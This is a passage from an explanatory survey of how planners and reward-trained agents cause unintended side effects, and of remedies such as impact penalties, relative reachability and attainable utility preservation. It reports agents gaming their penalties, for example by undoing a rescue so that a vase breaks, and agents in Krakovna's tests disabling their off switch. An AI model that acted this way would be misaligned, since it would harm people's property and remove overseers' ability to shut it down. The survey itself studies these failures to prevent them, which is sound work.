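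The definition supports only some of the ways planners manipulate goals. If γ is a goal, then "γ and γ′" and "γ or γ′" are also goals, but only under particular descriptions of the outcomes. Planners routinely split compound goals into their parts, which is not always valid.

Suppose a desk comes in two boxes, one with the top and one with the legs. The owner would most like both boxes in the new office, would next prefer both in the old one, where the desk is usable, and would least like them in different places. Moving both boxes is a goal, but moving the top alone is not, because it leaves the owner worse off if the legs stay behind. Doyle and colleagues give an abstract ranking of the same form. A planner that treats moving each box as a separate goal could move the top, fail to move the legs, and count the result as half a success.

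Wellman and Doyle note that subgoals can have undesirable side effects. The robot has to get to the office to deliver the parcel, but if it breaks a vase to get there, the result may not be an improvement. Designers can justify the usual planning operations only by adding assumptions, for example that the preference for one goal never depends on whether the others are met.

### The price of finding the best plan

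Decision theory offers utility functions as an alternative to goals. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so it can rank outcomes that the all-else-equal definition leaves unranked. Weld and Etzioni avoided utility functions mainly because the agent might have to examine every plan, which is a concern about computing time rather than any danger in maximizing.

Finding the best plan can take much more computation than finding any valid one. If a planner has 10 possible actions at every step, there are a million sequences of six actions. A solver that accepts any valid plan may find one early and stop, whereas an optimizing solver has to show that none of the other sequences is better. Good search methods can rule out many sequences at once, but not always enough to make the search practical.

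Complexity theory partly supports Weld and Etzioni's objection. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau's *On the Complexity of Blocks-World Planning* (1992) showed that finding a shortest plan for rearranging blocks is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Finding some plan is easy, because a planner can put all the blocks on the table and then build the required stacks. But Tom Bylander's *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) showed that for STRIPS tasks in general, deciding whether any plan exists is in the same class of very hard problems as deciding whether a plan of limited length exists. Settling for any plan therefore saves a lot of computation in some domains but doesn't remove the worst cases in others.

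The objection is also weaker for a planner that already looks for the lowest-cost plan. Such a planner has the drawbacks of optimizing anyway, and a penalty of 2 for a broken vase only changes one of the numbers it adds up.

A utility function doesn't have to be maximized either. Wellman and Doyle point out that Simon's satisfactory level can be a level of utility. Suppose a delivery is worth 1 and an intact vase 0.5, and the agent accepts any plan worth at least 1.2. In the original example without failures, the corridor plan is worth 1.5 and the direct plan 1, so only the corridor plan is acceptable. If the corridor is closed, the agent finds no acceptable plan and leaves the parcel where it is. This agent has a task it can finish and doesn't look for the best plan, but it protects the vase only because somebody thought to include the 0.5 in its utility function.

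A fixed limit could also replace Weld and Etzioni's min-consume constraint, which would make an agent use as few eggs as possible for an omelette. An any-plan solver can check the condition "Use no more than three eggs". But the cook then has to know that three is a sensible limit, whereas min-consume would have left the planner to work out the number.

### Foreseen but not intended

Philosophers of action had already studied the position of a planner that predicts it will break the vase and goes straight across anyway. In Bratman's (1987) theory, intentions are parts of plans that a person has adopted but not yet worked out in full. The theory distinguishes what people intend from what they merely expect to bring about. In a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, two bombers want to weaken an enemy. Terror Bomber plans to kill the children in a school to terrorize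 the population. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory and knows that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Both expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber seems to intend their deaths.

The difference affects what else each bomber can plan. Bratman explains in *Two Faces of Intention* that a person's intentions have to be consistent with one another. Terror Bomber therefore cannot also intend to have the school evacuated before the attack, but Strategic Bomber can. In the parcel example, the robot doesn't need the vase to break, so its plan would work just as well if someone moved the vase aside.

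Logicians who tried to capture this distinction ran into what they called the side-effect problem. In their models, an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, and has as a goal whatever is true in all the worlds it aims for. Suppose a patient wants a tooth filled and believes a filling always hurts. If she aims only for worlds she considers possible, every world she aims for contains both the filling and the pain, so the model implies that pain is one of her goals. *Pro-attitudes* calls this undesirable, because someone can have the goal of going to the dentist without the goal of suffering.

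*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) avoids the conclusion by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. According to Rao and Georgeff, that works only if the patient will at some point stop believing that the filling must hurt. If she always believes it, she is still committed to the pain in the model.

Rao and Georgeff's own solution allows the patient to aim for some worlds that she doesn't consider possible. Every world she believes possible must still have a counterpart among the worlds she aims for, so her goals stay realistic. But she may also aim for a world in which the filling is painless. The filling takes place in every world she aims for and the pain in only some of them, so the filling is a goal and the pain is not. In a second 1991 paper, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff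 acknowledged that their solution captured only a weak form of Bratman's asymmetry thesis. The thesis says that it is irrational to intend something while believing one won't do it, but not irrational to intend something without being sure one will.

Under these logics, the patient need not want the pain, just as the parcel planner need not want the vase to break. Rao and Georgeff note that she can still use her belief about the pain when she makes plans, for instance by taking a strong painkiller with her. But she will do so only if she wants to avoid pain, and none of these logics' axioms give her that desire.

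If she adopts the goal of never being in pain, Rao and Georgeff's rules require every world she believes possible to have a counterpart among the worlds she aims for, and that counterpart contains only futures she believes possible. A filling hurts in all of those futures, so she must give up either the filling or the goal of never being in pain. In the parcel example, an agent can keep both parcel-in-office and vase-intact as goals as long as the corridor is open. As in classical planning, an unwanted effect constrains such an agent only once the agent has a goal about it.

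Bratman gives foreseen effects a role earlier, while a person is still deciding. Strategic Bomber worries about the children and counts their deaths as a serious cost before concluding that the military gain outweighs it. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, explains that Bratman wants people to choose between whole scenarios, side effects included. This is meant to rule out an irrational strategy that Bratman calls "Divide and Ignore", in which someone notices an option's costs but never asks how they bear on the decision as a whole. The resulting intention can be narrower than the decision, because a person may have policies incompatible with intending some of the effects.

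Rozeboom objects that this explains only cases where a person happens to have such a policy, and that merely believing the bad side effects will occur would also be enough to avoid Divide and Ignore. Rozeboom thinks a decision has to include the foreseen bad side effects because it settles what to do, and people cannot settle that until they are willing to bear them. A father who chooses a job interview over collecting his child from school, but merely predicts that he will leave the child there, hasn't fully made up his mind.

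On either account, the parcel planner resembles someone who separates intended effects from foreseen ones and ignores the foreseen ones. It computes that the vase will break, then compares plans only by the number of actions. The traditional doctrine of double effect, which the example of the two bombers illustrates, would rule this out. It permits an action with a foreseen bad effect only if the agent doesn't intend that effect and the good achieved is proportionate to the harm. The logics of Cohen and Levesque and of Rao and Georgeff formalize the requirement about intention. Judging proportion requires comparing the value of a vase with the value of saving one step, and a goal condition includes neither value.

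## Can a planner be made to change as little as possible?

Even without information about what a vase is worth, a planner can treat every change that isn't part of the goal as possible harm and look for the plan with the fewest such changes. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen and colleagues worked out how to do this in classical planning. They also developed two alternatives that count how often a plan interferes with other agents.

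### Counting changed facts

The simplest way to count side effects is to compare the first state of a plan with the last. A fluent that is false at the start and true at the end is a *fluent side effect*, unless the goal includes it. If a fluent is true at the start and false at the end, its negation is a fluent side effect. A plan is *fluent-preserving* if no other plan for the same goal has fewer fluent side effects.

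In the parcel example, the three-action plan has four fluent side effects: the robot is in the office, the robot is no longer in the store, the parcel is no longer in the store, and the vase is broken. The corridor plan has only the first three, so it is the fluent-preserving plan, even though the goal doesn't mention the vase and nobody has specified a penalty for breaking it.

Ordinary planners add up the costs of actions and don't compare states. Klassen and colleagues therefore rewrite the problem so that the cheapest plan is also the one that changes the fewest facts:

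1. Every original action costs 0 and is available only until the plan has "ended".
2. A new action, *end*, has the original goal as its precondition. After it, the original actions are no longer available.
3. Each fluent outside the goal gets two new actions, *check* and *cross*, which are available only after *end*. Check requires the fluent to have its starting value and costs 0. Cross requires it to have changed and costs 1. Either action marks the fluent as noted.
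4. The new goal is that the plan has ended and every fluent outside the original goal has been noted.

The *end* action is essential. Without it, the planner could check off the vase as intact and break it afterwards.

The parcel example has nine fluents outside the goal, so the rewritten problem has nine check actions and nine cross actions.

| Part of the rewritten plan | Straight across | Corridor |
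|---|---|---|
| Original actions, at 0 each | 3 | 4 |
| End, at 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Check actions, at 0 each | 5 | 6 |
| Cross actions, at 1 each | 4 | 3 |
| Total cost | 4 | 3 |

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that the total cost equals the number of fluent side effects. Because the original actions have zero cost, the planner would choose the corridor even if it were a hundred steps long. A designer who wants to avoid long detours has to give steps a cost again, and so has to decide how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid changing one fact.

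### Counting blocked goals and policies

The two alternatives count harm to other agents instead of changed facts. A plan has a *goal side effect* on another agent if that agent could have reached some goal from the starting state but cannot reach it from the final state. It has a *policy side effect* if the other agent's policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, would have reached the goal from the starting state but does not from the final state. If a goal becomes unreachable, every policy for reaching it fails, but a policy can also fail while the goal is still reachable another way.

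To compare plans, the planner needs a list of goals or policies that other agents might have, each with a weight. A plan's score is the total weight of those it blocks, and lower is better.

Klassen and colleagues illustrate this with their Canadian wildlife domain. A robot truck has to cross a grid with walls to reach a factory. The truck leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals.

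The truck can clean up to three cells on the way. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, Klassen and McIlraith compare different choices of cells. Cleaning one set lets the beaver reach both the tree and the wood, but leaves the raccoon cut off from the fountain. Cleaning another lets the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain, though not by its usual path. Each plan blocks one goal, but the first blocks one policy and the second blocks two, because the raccoon has to find a new route. The truck would have to clean four cells to keep all three goals reachable.

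The weights can represent how likely each goal is. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that the next animal to act is the beaver heading for the tree, a 0.1 probability that it is the beaver heading for the wood, and a 0.4 probability that it is the raccoon. The plan that cuts off the raccoon then scores 0.4 and the plan that cuts off the wood scores 0.1, so the truck should keep the fountain reachable.

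Earlier penalties for reward-trained agents were based only on what the agent itself would still be able to do. Klassen and colleagues show what this misses with the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can still get the object down, but shorter people can't.

A planner can minimize blocked goals with a similar rewriting of the planning problem. Once it has achieved its own goal, it copies the state. It then tries to reach each listed goal using the actions of the agent who has that goal, restoring the copied state before each attempt. If it gives up on a goal, it incurs a penalty equal to the goal's weight. In effect, it has to solve a planning problem for every goal on the list.

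### What the experiments found

Klassen and colleagues tested the methods on the wildlife problem and on versions of three standard benchmarks. In zenotravel, aircraft carry passengers. In floortile, robots paint floor tiles, and no robot can stand on a painted tile. In storage, hoists move crates into depots. Each column of the table gives results for ordinary planning, then fluent-preserving planning, then, where it applies, the method designed to minimize the quantity in that column.

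| Problem | Changed facts (ordinary, fluent-preserving) | Blocked policies (ordinary, fluent-preserving, policy-preserving) | Blocked goals (ordinary, fluent-preserving, goal-preserving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 17, 13 | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| zeno-a | 7, 5 | 4, 4, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| zeno-b | 5, 5 | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| zeno-c | 5, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| floortile-a | 6, 2 | 4, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
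| floortile-b | 5, 1 | 4, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| floortile-c | 5, 1 | 8, 5, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| storage-a | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| storage-b | 8, 5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| storage-c | 14, 10 | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Total | 77, 50 | 40, 33, 11 (of 52 listed) | 6, 4, 1 (of 27 listed) |

Fluent-preserving plans changed 35% fewer facts than ordinary plans but blocked only 18% fewer policies. In the wildlife problem, they reduced the changed facts from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three animals' goals. An oily cell counts as one change whether it lies in an empty corner or across the only path to the fountain, so the planner had no more reason to clean the path than the corner. In floortile-a, the changed facts fell from six to two, but one of the other agents' goals became unreachable, while ordinary planning had blocked none. Changing fewer facts did keep three goals reachable in floortile-c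 and storage-c.

The goal-preserving and policy-preserving planners did much better, but each had the advantage of receiving in advance the list it would be scored on. The fluent-preserving planner received no information about other agents. There were only ten distinct problems, and most had no blocked goals to begin with, so the totals demonstrate the methods but do not estimate how well they work in general.

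All three methods were slow. Ordinary planning took about half a second, and each alternative took at least ten times as long, including the time to rewrite the problem. Goal-preserving planning took up to 97 seconds. Irrelevant objects made the delay worse. When the researchers added two duplicates of every object in storage-c except the hoists, ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds, but fluent-preserving planning went from 7 seconds to 164. This is a problem because the method is most useful for models with large vocabularies, such as those learned from data.

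### Why the number of changes is a poor guide to harm

The count depends on how finely the designer describes each part of the world. Suppose the corridor in the parcel example has two lamps that motion sensors switch on, and the designer adds a fluent for each. The corridor plan now changes five facts and the direct plan still changes four, so a fluent-preserving planner breaks the vase to avoid switching on two lamps. The designer could reverse the result by adding fluents for the water and the flowers in the vase.

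Fodor calls every particle a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so switching the fridge off would count as a side effect for every particle in the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that logic can represent this effect concisely, so better notation wouldn't solve the problem.

The entry compares this with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every green emerald anyone has examined so far is also grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". The puzzle also matters for counting changes, because an untouched emerald stays green but stops being grue at t. In a vocabulary that contains "grue", leaving the emerald alone counts as a change.

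Weights are a partial answer, since a designer can make a broken vase count for more than a lamp. But someone must then think of the vase and decide what it is worth, which the count was supposed to avoid. Counting blocked goals is a better answer, because adding fluents for lamps doesn't change whether someone who wants to put flowers in the vase can do so. But neither method can protect a vase for which the model has no fluent, as Klassen and McIlraith acknowledge.

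Some changes are unavoidable. Every parcel plan moves the robot to the office and takes the parcel from the store. Klassen and McIlraith call such changes *necessary* side effects, and they call changes that only some plans cause *discretionary*. In the parcel example, the necessary side effects add three to the score of both plans, so counting them favors neither plan, and only the vase affects the choice.

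Necessary side effects can also serve as a warning. Planners routinely look for landmarks, conditions that every plan must make true at some point, to help guide their search. If the corridor were closed, a broken vase would be a landmark of the delivery task. Klassen and McIlraith suggest that an undesirable landmark might be a reason not to pursue the goal at all.

Welcome changes are a more serious problem. If a robot could shut a dripping tap on its way past, a fluent-preserving planner would leave it dripping, since shutting it adds one to the count. Shutting the tap wouldn't worsen a goal-preserving planner's score, but it wouldn't improve it either, because that score covers only goals that were reachable at the start.

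Comparing only the first and last states misses temporary changes. In an example from Klassen and McIlraith, someone goes shopping, leaves the front door open and locks it on returning. The door ends up as it started, though a burglar could have walked in while the person was out. Klassen and McIlraith define a stricter measure, which adds up the differences between the starting state and each later state, but they didn't develop a way to compute plans that minimize it.

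A list of protected goals can be incomplete. If someone lists the beaver's two goals but forgets the raccoon, the truck uses its whole cleaning allowance for the beaver and gets a perfect score while cutting off the fountain. Klassen and colleagues warn that protecting some goals could disrupt the environment further and block goals that nobody had considered. They add that someone could misuse the method by having a planner restrict other agents on purpose. Even a complete list covers only what the next agent may want to do. The method doesn't look ahead to a series of later goals, or handle agents that act at the same time.

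### Can other actions undo the change?

A change that someone can undo is usually less serious than a permanent one, so a planner might pay special attention to irreversible actions. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) studies how to identify such actions. An action is reversible in a given state if some sequence of other actions leads back to that state. It is *uniformly* reversible if the same sequence, called a reverse plan, works whatever the starting state.

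None of the five actions in the parcel example is reversible, because the model has no action that takes the robot back to the store or puts the parcel back. By this test, walking to the office is as permanent as breaking the vase. If the designer adds actions for returning to the store, the robot can undo its walk but still cannot mend the vase. An action can therefore count as irreversible only because the model leaves out the actions that would undo it.

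Uniform reversibility is a demanding standard because one reverse plan must work in every state. Suppose the robot can also mend vases. After it goes straight across, the vase is broken whether or not it was broken before, so a reverse plan that mends the vase restores the original state only if the vase was intact. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (2026), give the general rule that one reverse plan works in every state only if neither the action nor the reverse plan involves any fact outside the action's precondition. Going straight across breaks this rule because it affects the vase but has no precondition about it.

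The 2026 work also lets a planner check a general action, such as loading a package onto a truck, once instead of separately for every package and truck. Med, Chrpa and colleagues studied actions with uncertain outcomes in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*. Deciding whether an action is reversible is at least as hard as planning if the reverse plan can have any length. The checks are still useful in practice. Morak and colleagues mention cloud management, where a system can check whether it can undo an operation and tell the user if it can't.

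Still, whether an action can be reversed doesn't determine whether it is harmful. Breaking eggs for an omelette is permanent but harmless, while abandoning a steamroller on a busy road is dangerous even though it is easy to reverse.

### Asking which changes are acceptable

If the model does not specify which changes matter, the planner can ask the user. Asking about every fact would be tedious, so Zhang, Durfee and Singh (*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, 2018) looked for the few questions most worth asking. They used Markov decision processes, in which actions can have uncertain outcomes and earn rewards.

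The agent sorts the features of its surroundings into those it knows it may change (free), those it knows it may not change (locked), and those about which it has no instructions (unknown). Until it learns otherwise, it treats unknown features as locked. It looks for a *safely-optimal* policy, the best one that never changes a locked or unknown feature, even temporarily. Unlike a fluent-preserving planner, which accepts whichever plan changes least, this agent changes only what it knows it may change.

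In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. Other routes require the robot to open a door, and some of these also require it to move a box that may contain something fragile. The robot needs to ask about a feature only if, for some set of answers, its best policy would change that feature. Its best policy never changes one of the three boxes or one of the doors, so it never asks about them. In the parcel example, the robot only needs to ask whether it may break the vase to save a step.

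If the robot can ask about only a few relevant features, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much better the robot could have done by asking something else. Suppose the robot may ask one question, and a route that changes nothing takes 10 steps, one that crosses the carpet takes 4, and one that moves a box takes 7.

| Question | Worst case | Result | Result with the other question | Regret |
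|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I dirty the carpet? | No, but moving the box was fine | 10 steps | 7 steps | 3 |
| May I move the box? | No, but dirtying the carpet was fine | 10 steps | 4 steps | 6 |

The robot should therefore ask about the carpet. When there are many features, checking every possible set of questions takes too long. Zhang and colleagues proved that their algorithm can skip many of the sets and still find one with the smallest maximum regret.

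They tested it in 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. The algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, with less computation. A faster method, which builds up the set of questions greedily, did about as well when the robot could ask about very few carpets but did worse than the algorithm as that number grew. The algorithm's advantage over the faster method was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

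The grid always contained a route without carpets, so the robot had a safe policy before it asked anything. A later paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, drops this assumption. Its agent tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. If the corridor were closed, the parcel robot could use this method to ask about the vase, and abandon the delivery if the answer was no.

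Both methods assume that the agent's model is complete and that the user answers correctly. For agents whose models leave out the side effect, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) proposes learning from users' feedback and altering the agent's surroundings to reduce the damage.

### Working out what the user expected

People may find it easier to describe how they would do a task than to list everything they want from it. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) use such a description to recover the missing parts of a goal. In their example, a user asks a robot for tea. The quickest plan uses poor tea leaves from the bottom of the cupboard, but the user wanted good ones and forgot to say so. The user also suggests a plan, which is to fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't follow this plan because it can't climb ladders.

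The plan still contains useful information. The robot simulates it in a model of what the user believes about the robot and its surroundings. If G is the stated goal, G* the goal the user really has, and S the state the user expects at the end, then

G ⊆ G* ⊆ S.

If the robot can find a plan of its own that makes everything in S true, it has satisfied G* without knowing exactly what G* is. Otherwise it asks about individual facts, such as whether the user would mind if the tea were made without water. Asking "Is that all you want?" wouldn't work, because the user may never have imagined tea without water.

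To decide what to ask, the robot looks for facts that explain why the user's plan is longer than necessary. The probability that a fact f belongs to G* is proportional to

e^(−β·|C − C_f|),

where C is the cost of the user's plan, C_f is the cost of the cheapest plan in the user's model that achieves both G and f, and β reflects how rationally the user plans. Suppose β is 1, the user's plan costs 8 and plain tea would cost 4. If tea with good leaves costs 8, that fact gets a relative weight of e⁰ = 1. A fact that adds nothing to the cost gets e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. The use of the ladder also explains the detour, so the robot may have to ask whether the user cares about the ladder itself.

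This method can protect the vase even when the user is mistaken about the robot's actions. Suppose the user suggests going straight across, not realizing that this would break the vase. In the user's model the vase survives, so vase-intact is in S. The robot's model correctly predicts that the vase would break. The robot finds that the corridor plan makes everything in S true, so it takes the corridor without asking any questions.

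Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 benchmark problems. They hid one condition of each goal and created the user's mistaken model by randomly deleting preconditions and delete effects. In 13 problems, the robot found a suitable plan without asking anything. In the others it had to ask questions, with an average of 6.4 out of a possible 7 in one blocks problem and 29.3 out of 55 in one rover problem.

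The method assumes that the robot already knows what the user believes, which is a large assumption. No human users took part in the test. The method also protects only what the user expects to be true at the end, so the designer has to add fluents for things that should stay false. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) applies the idea of mismatched expectations to rewards instead of goals.

### Side effects on what people believe

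A robot can cause trouble without damaging any object, by changing what people know or believe. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) define an epistemic side effect as a change to an agent's knowledge or beliefs that the objective doesn't specify. If a robot moves the plates to another cupboard, the people in the house now have a false belief about where the plates are. A robot can also leave people ignorant, for instance by changing a password. Even a true belief can be unwelcome, as when someone finds out about their own surprise party.

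Klassen and colleagues tested a remedy in a simulated kitchen, using an agent that learns from rewards. The remedy builds on *Be Considerate*, by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), which rewards an agent partly for how well others can do afterwards. The new version also accounts for what the other person has been able to observe.

In the simulation, the robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooks a meal and puts everything away. A robot that considers only its own task leaves everything in the nearer cupboard. Someone looking for the dishes then needs seven extra steps, and someone who checks only one cupboard never finds them. A robot that assumes the person can see everything puts everything in the cupboard more convenient for the person, who doesn't know to look there for the utensils. The robot with the new reward spends four extra steps putting each item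 back where the person expects it.

In another test, the robot goes round a "Wet Floor" sign instead of knocking it over, so the person doesn't slip. In a third, it closes a cupboard that contains expired food, because the person would see the food but not notice that it had expired. This prevents an illness by keeping the person ignorant, and the reward does not directly penalise causing ignorance or false beliefs. The researchers wrote the person's behaviour by hand, whereas a real robot would have to learn how people form beliefs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) cites this work in developing agents with a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs to others.

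Classical planners can also take beliefs into account. In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith added optional preferences about beliefs to a planner, such as that every agent should have correct beliefs about every fact. They tested it on puzzles in which agents move around and tell one another secrets. In one puzzle with eight agents, a plan for the goal alone took 4 actions. With the preference for correct beliefs, the plan grew to 19 actions and satisfied 63 of a possible 64 preferences. Most of the extra actions only spread secrets that the goal didn't require anyone to share.

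## How did the same problem reappear in agents trained on rewards?

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually learns which choices bring the highest total. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. It takes the place of the planner's goal condition, and leaving something out of it has much the same effect.

Shah and colleagues write the reward for a state s as a weighted sum of n features:

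r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + … + θₙfₙ(s).

Each feature f measures something about the state, such as the number of broken vases, and its weight θ sets how much the feature counts in the sum. Leaving a feature out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

Suppose the parcel robot earns 10 for a delivery and loses 1 for each action. The route through the vase takes three actions and earns 7, while the corridor takes four and earns 6, so the robot learns to break the vase. If the designer subtracts 2 for a broken vase, the vase route earns 5 and the robot learns to use the corridor. Any penalty above 1 is enough, as it was for the planner that looks for an optimal plan. A reward-trained agent is more like that planner than like one that accepts any valid plan, because training favours a higher score even when the difference is small.

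### "Perform task X"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, presented side effects to machine-learning researchers as one of five practical problems. Its example is a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalize breaking it, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. Amodei and colleagues concluded that designers often write a reward for "perform task X" when they mean something more like "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

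"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave two reasons to look for a general remedy. Side effects are similar across tasks. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Side effects are also likely to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. The second reason is weaker when the current state is bad, such as when a tap is dripping.

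"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested, among other things, penalizing an agent's influence over its surroundings, measured by how precisely it controls what happens next. The paper also noted that this measure is a poor guide to harm. A button that cuts off power to a million houses counts as very little influence, because the agent can only press it or not. The penalty could also lead an agent to destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

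### Three baselines

Their other main suggestion, an impact measure, became the subject of most of the later work. At each step, the agent receives

r(s, a) − λ · d(s′, b),

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, b is the baseline state, d measures how far apart the two are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Designers have to choose both the baseline and the distance. Krakovna and colleagues, in their work on relative reachability, showed that each choice can create bad incentives of its own.

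The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works well if the agent is the only source of change, but otherwise the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause. In one test world, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. In a similar test by Shah and colleagues, a toy train runs round a track, and an agent penalized for any difference from the starting state immediately breaks the train to stop it moving.

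The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But if the object on the belt is a vase that will fall off the end and break, the agent might earn 50 points for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so keeping it safe counts as an impact. If the agent loses 1 point for each step in which the world differs from the baseline, and 18 steps remain, leaving the vase safe earns 50 − 18 = 32. Putting it back on the belt, where it breaks after three steps, earns 50 − 3 = 47. The agent therefore scores higher by undoing its own rescue, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

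The stepwise inaction baseline compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, doing nothing at that step would not save it. Researchers therefore simulate two futures, one starting with the action and one with inaction, and have the agent do nothing afterward in both.

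*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which even this correction fails. An agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whatever it does next. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so walking away adds no penalty and closing the door doesn't reduce the earlier one.

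| Baseline | The agent's world is compared with | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | It takes away the customer's sushi |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | It rescues a vase, then lets it break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | It leaves the door open and the wind breaks the vase |

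A penalty with a bad baseline can be worse than no penalty. In the 2018 experiments, a score of 1 meant ideal behaviour and 0 meant the behaviour the test was designed to detect. An agent without a penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the test with the vase on the belt. Some agents penalized with the starting-state baseline scored 0 in the sushi test, and some penalized with the inaction baseline scored 0 in the vase test.

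"Doing nothing" can also be hard to define. A robot that stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Krakovna and colleagues note that a stepwise penalty would not discourage an agent driving on a winding road from spilling coffee in the car, because if the agent did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee would spill anyway.

### What the agent can still reach

The simplest distance based on reversibility measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Once that is impossible, the penalty is at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead considers every possible state x:

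d(s′, b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(b, x) − R(s′, x), 0).

Here |S| is the number of states, and R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (already there). The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

In one test puzzle, a box blocks the agent's path. Pushing it down into a corner is quickest, but nobody can get it out again. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer but leaves it movable. Neither push lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The simple penalty was therefore the same for both, and the agent pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it pushed the box to the right.

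The penalty still has a weakness, because each additional piece of irreversible damage can add less to it than the one before. Suppose a robot in a room with ten vases can break any of them but mend none, and each combination of broken and intact vases is one state. If we ignore how easily each state can be reached, the robot can reach all 1,024 states at the start and 512 after breaking one vase, so the penalty is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 after two breakages and 0.875 after three, and the tenth adds less than 0.001. A robot that can't avoid breaking one vase therefore has much less reason to spare the others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps learned from people's feedback.

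Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with other tasks the agent might have. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent n auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could earn on the i-th of these if it took action a now and then pursued only that reward. In a later version, the agent trains on

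R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where R is the reward for the real task and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose the parcel robot has two auxiliary tasks, each worth 10 if it does nothing, and one of them needs the vase. Going straight across leaves the first at 10 and reduces the second to 4, an average change of 3. With λ = 1, this penalty outweighs the single point that the shortcut saves. If each of the two corridor actions changes both values by 0.1, that route's penalty is only 0.2.

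The designer doesn't have to include the vase in any auxiliary task. Turner and colleagues argued that damage tends to make many tasks harder at once, so preserving the agent's ability to do a few random tasks often preserves its ability to do the one the designer intended. In the box puzzle, five random reward functions were enough.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. A penalty on losses alone would not do this, because an agent that stays on can do more than one that is switched off. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch, while those penalized for any change in ability did not. But the version of AUP that learned without a model of its world failed a similar test, because it compared only one step ahead and the shutdown came later.

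### Results in SafeLife

These experiments took place in tiny grid worlds. *SafeLife* is a much larger test environment, where the agent moves among patterns of cells that grow and die according to the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Wainwright and Eckersley introduced it in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), where they wrote that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments.

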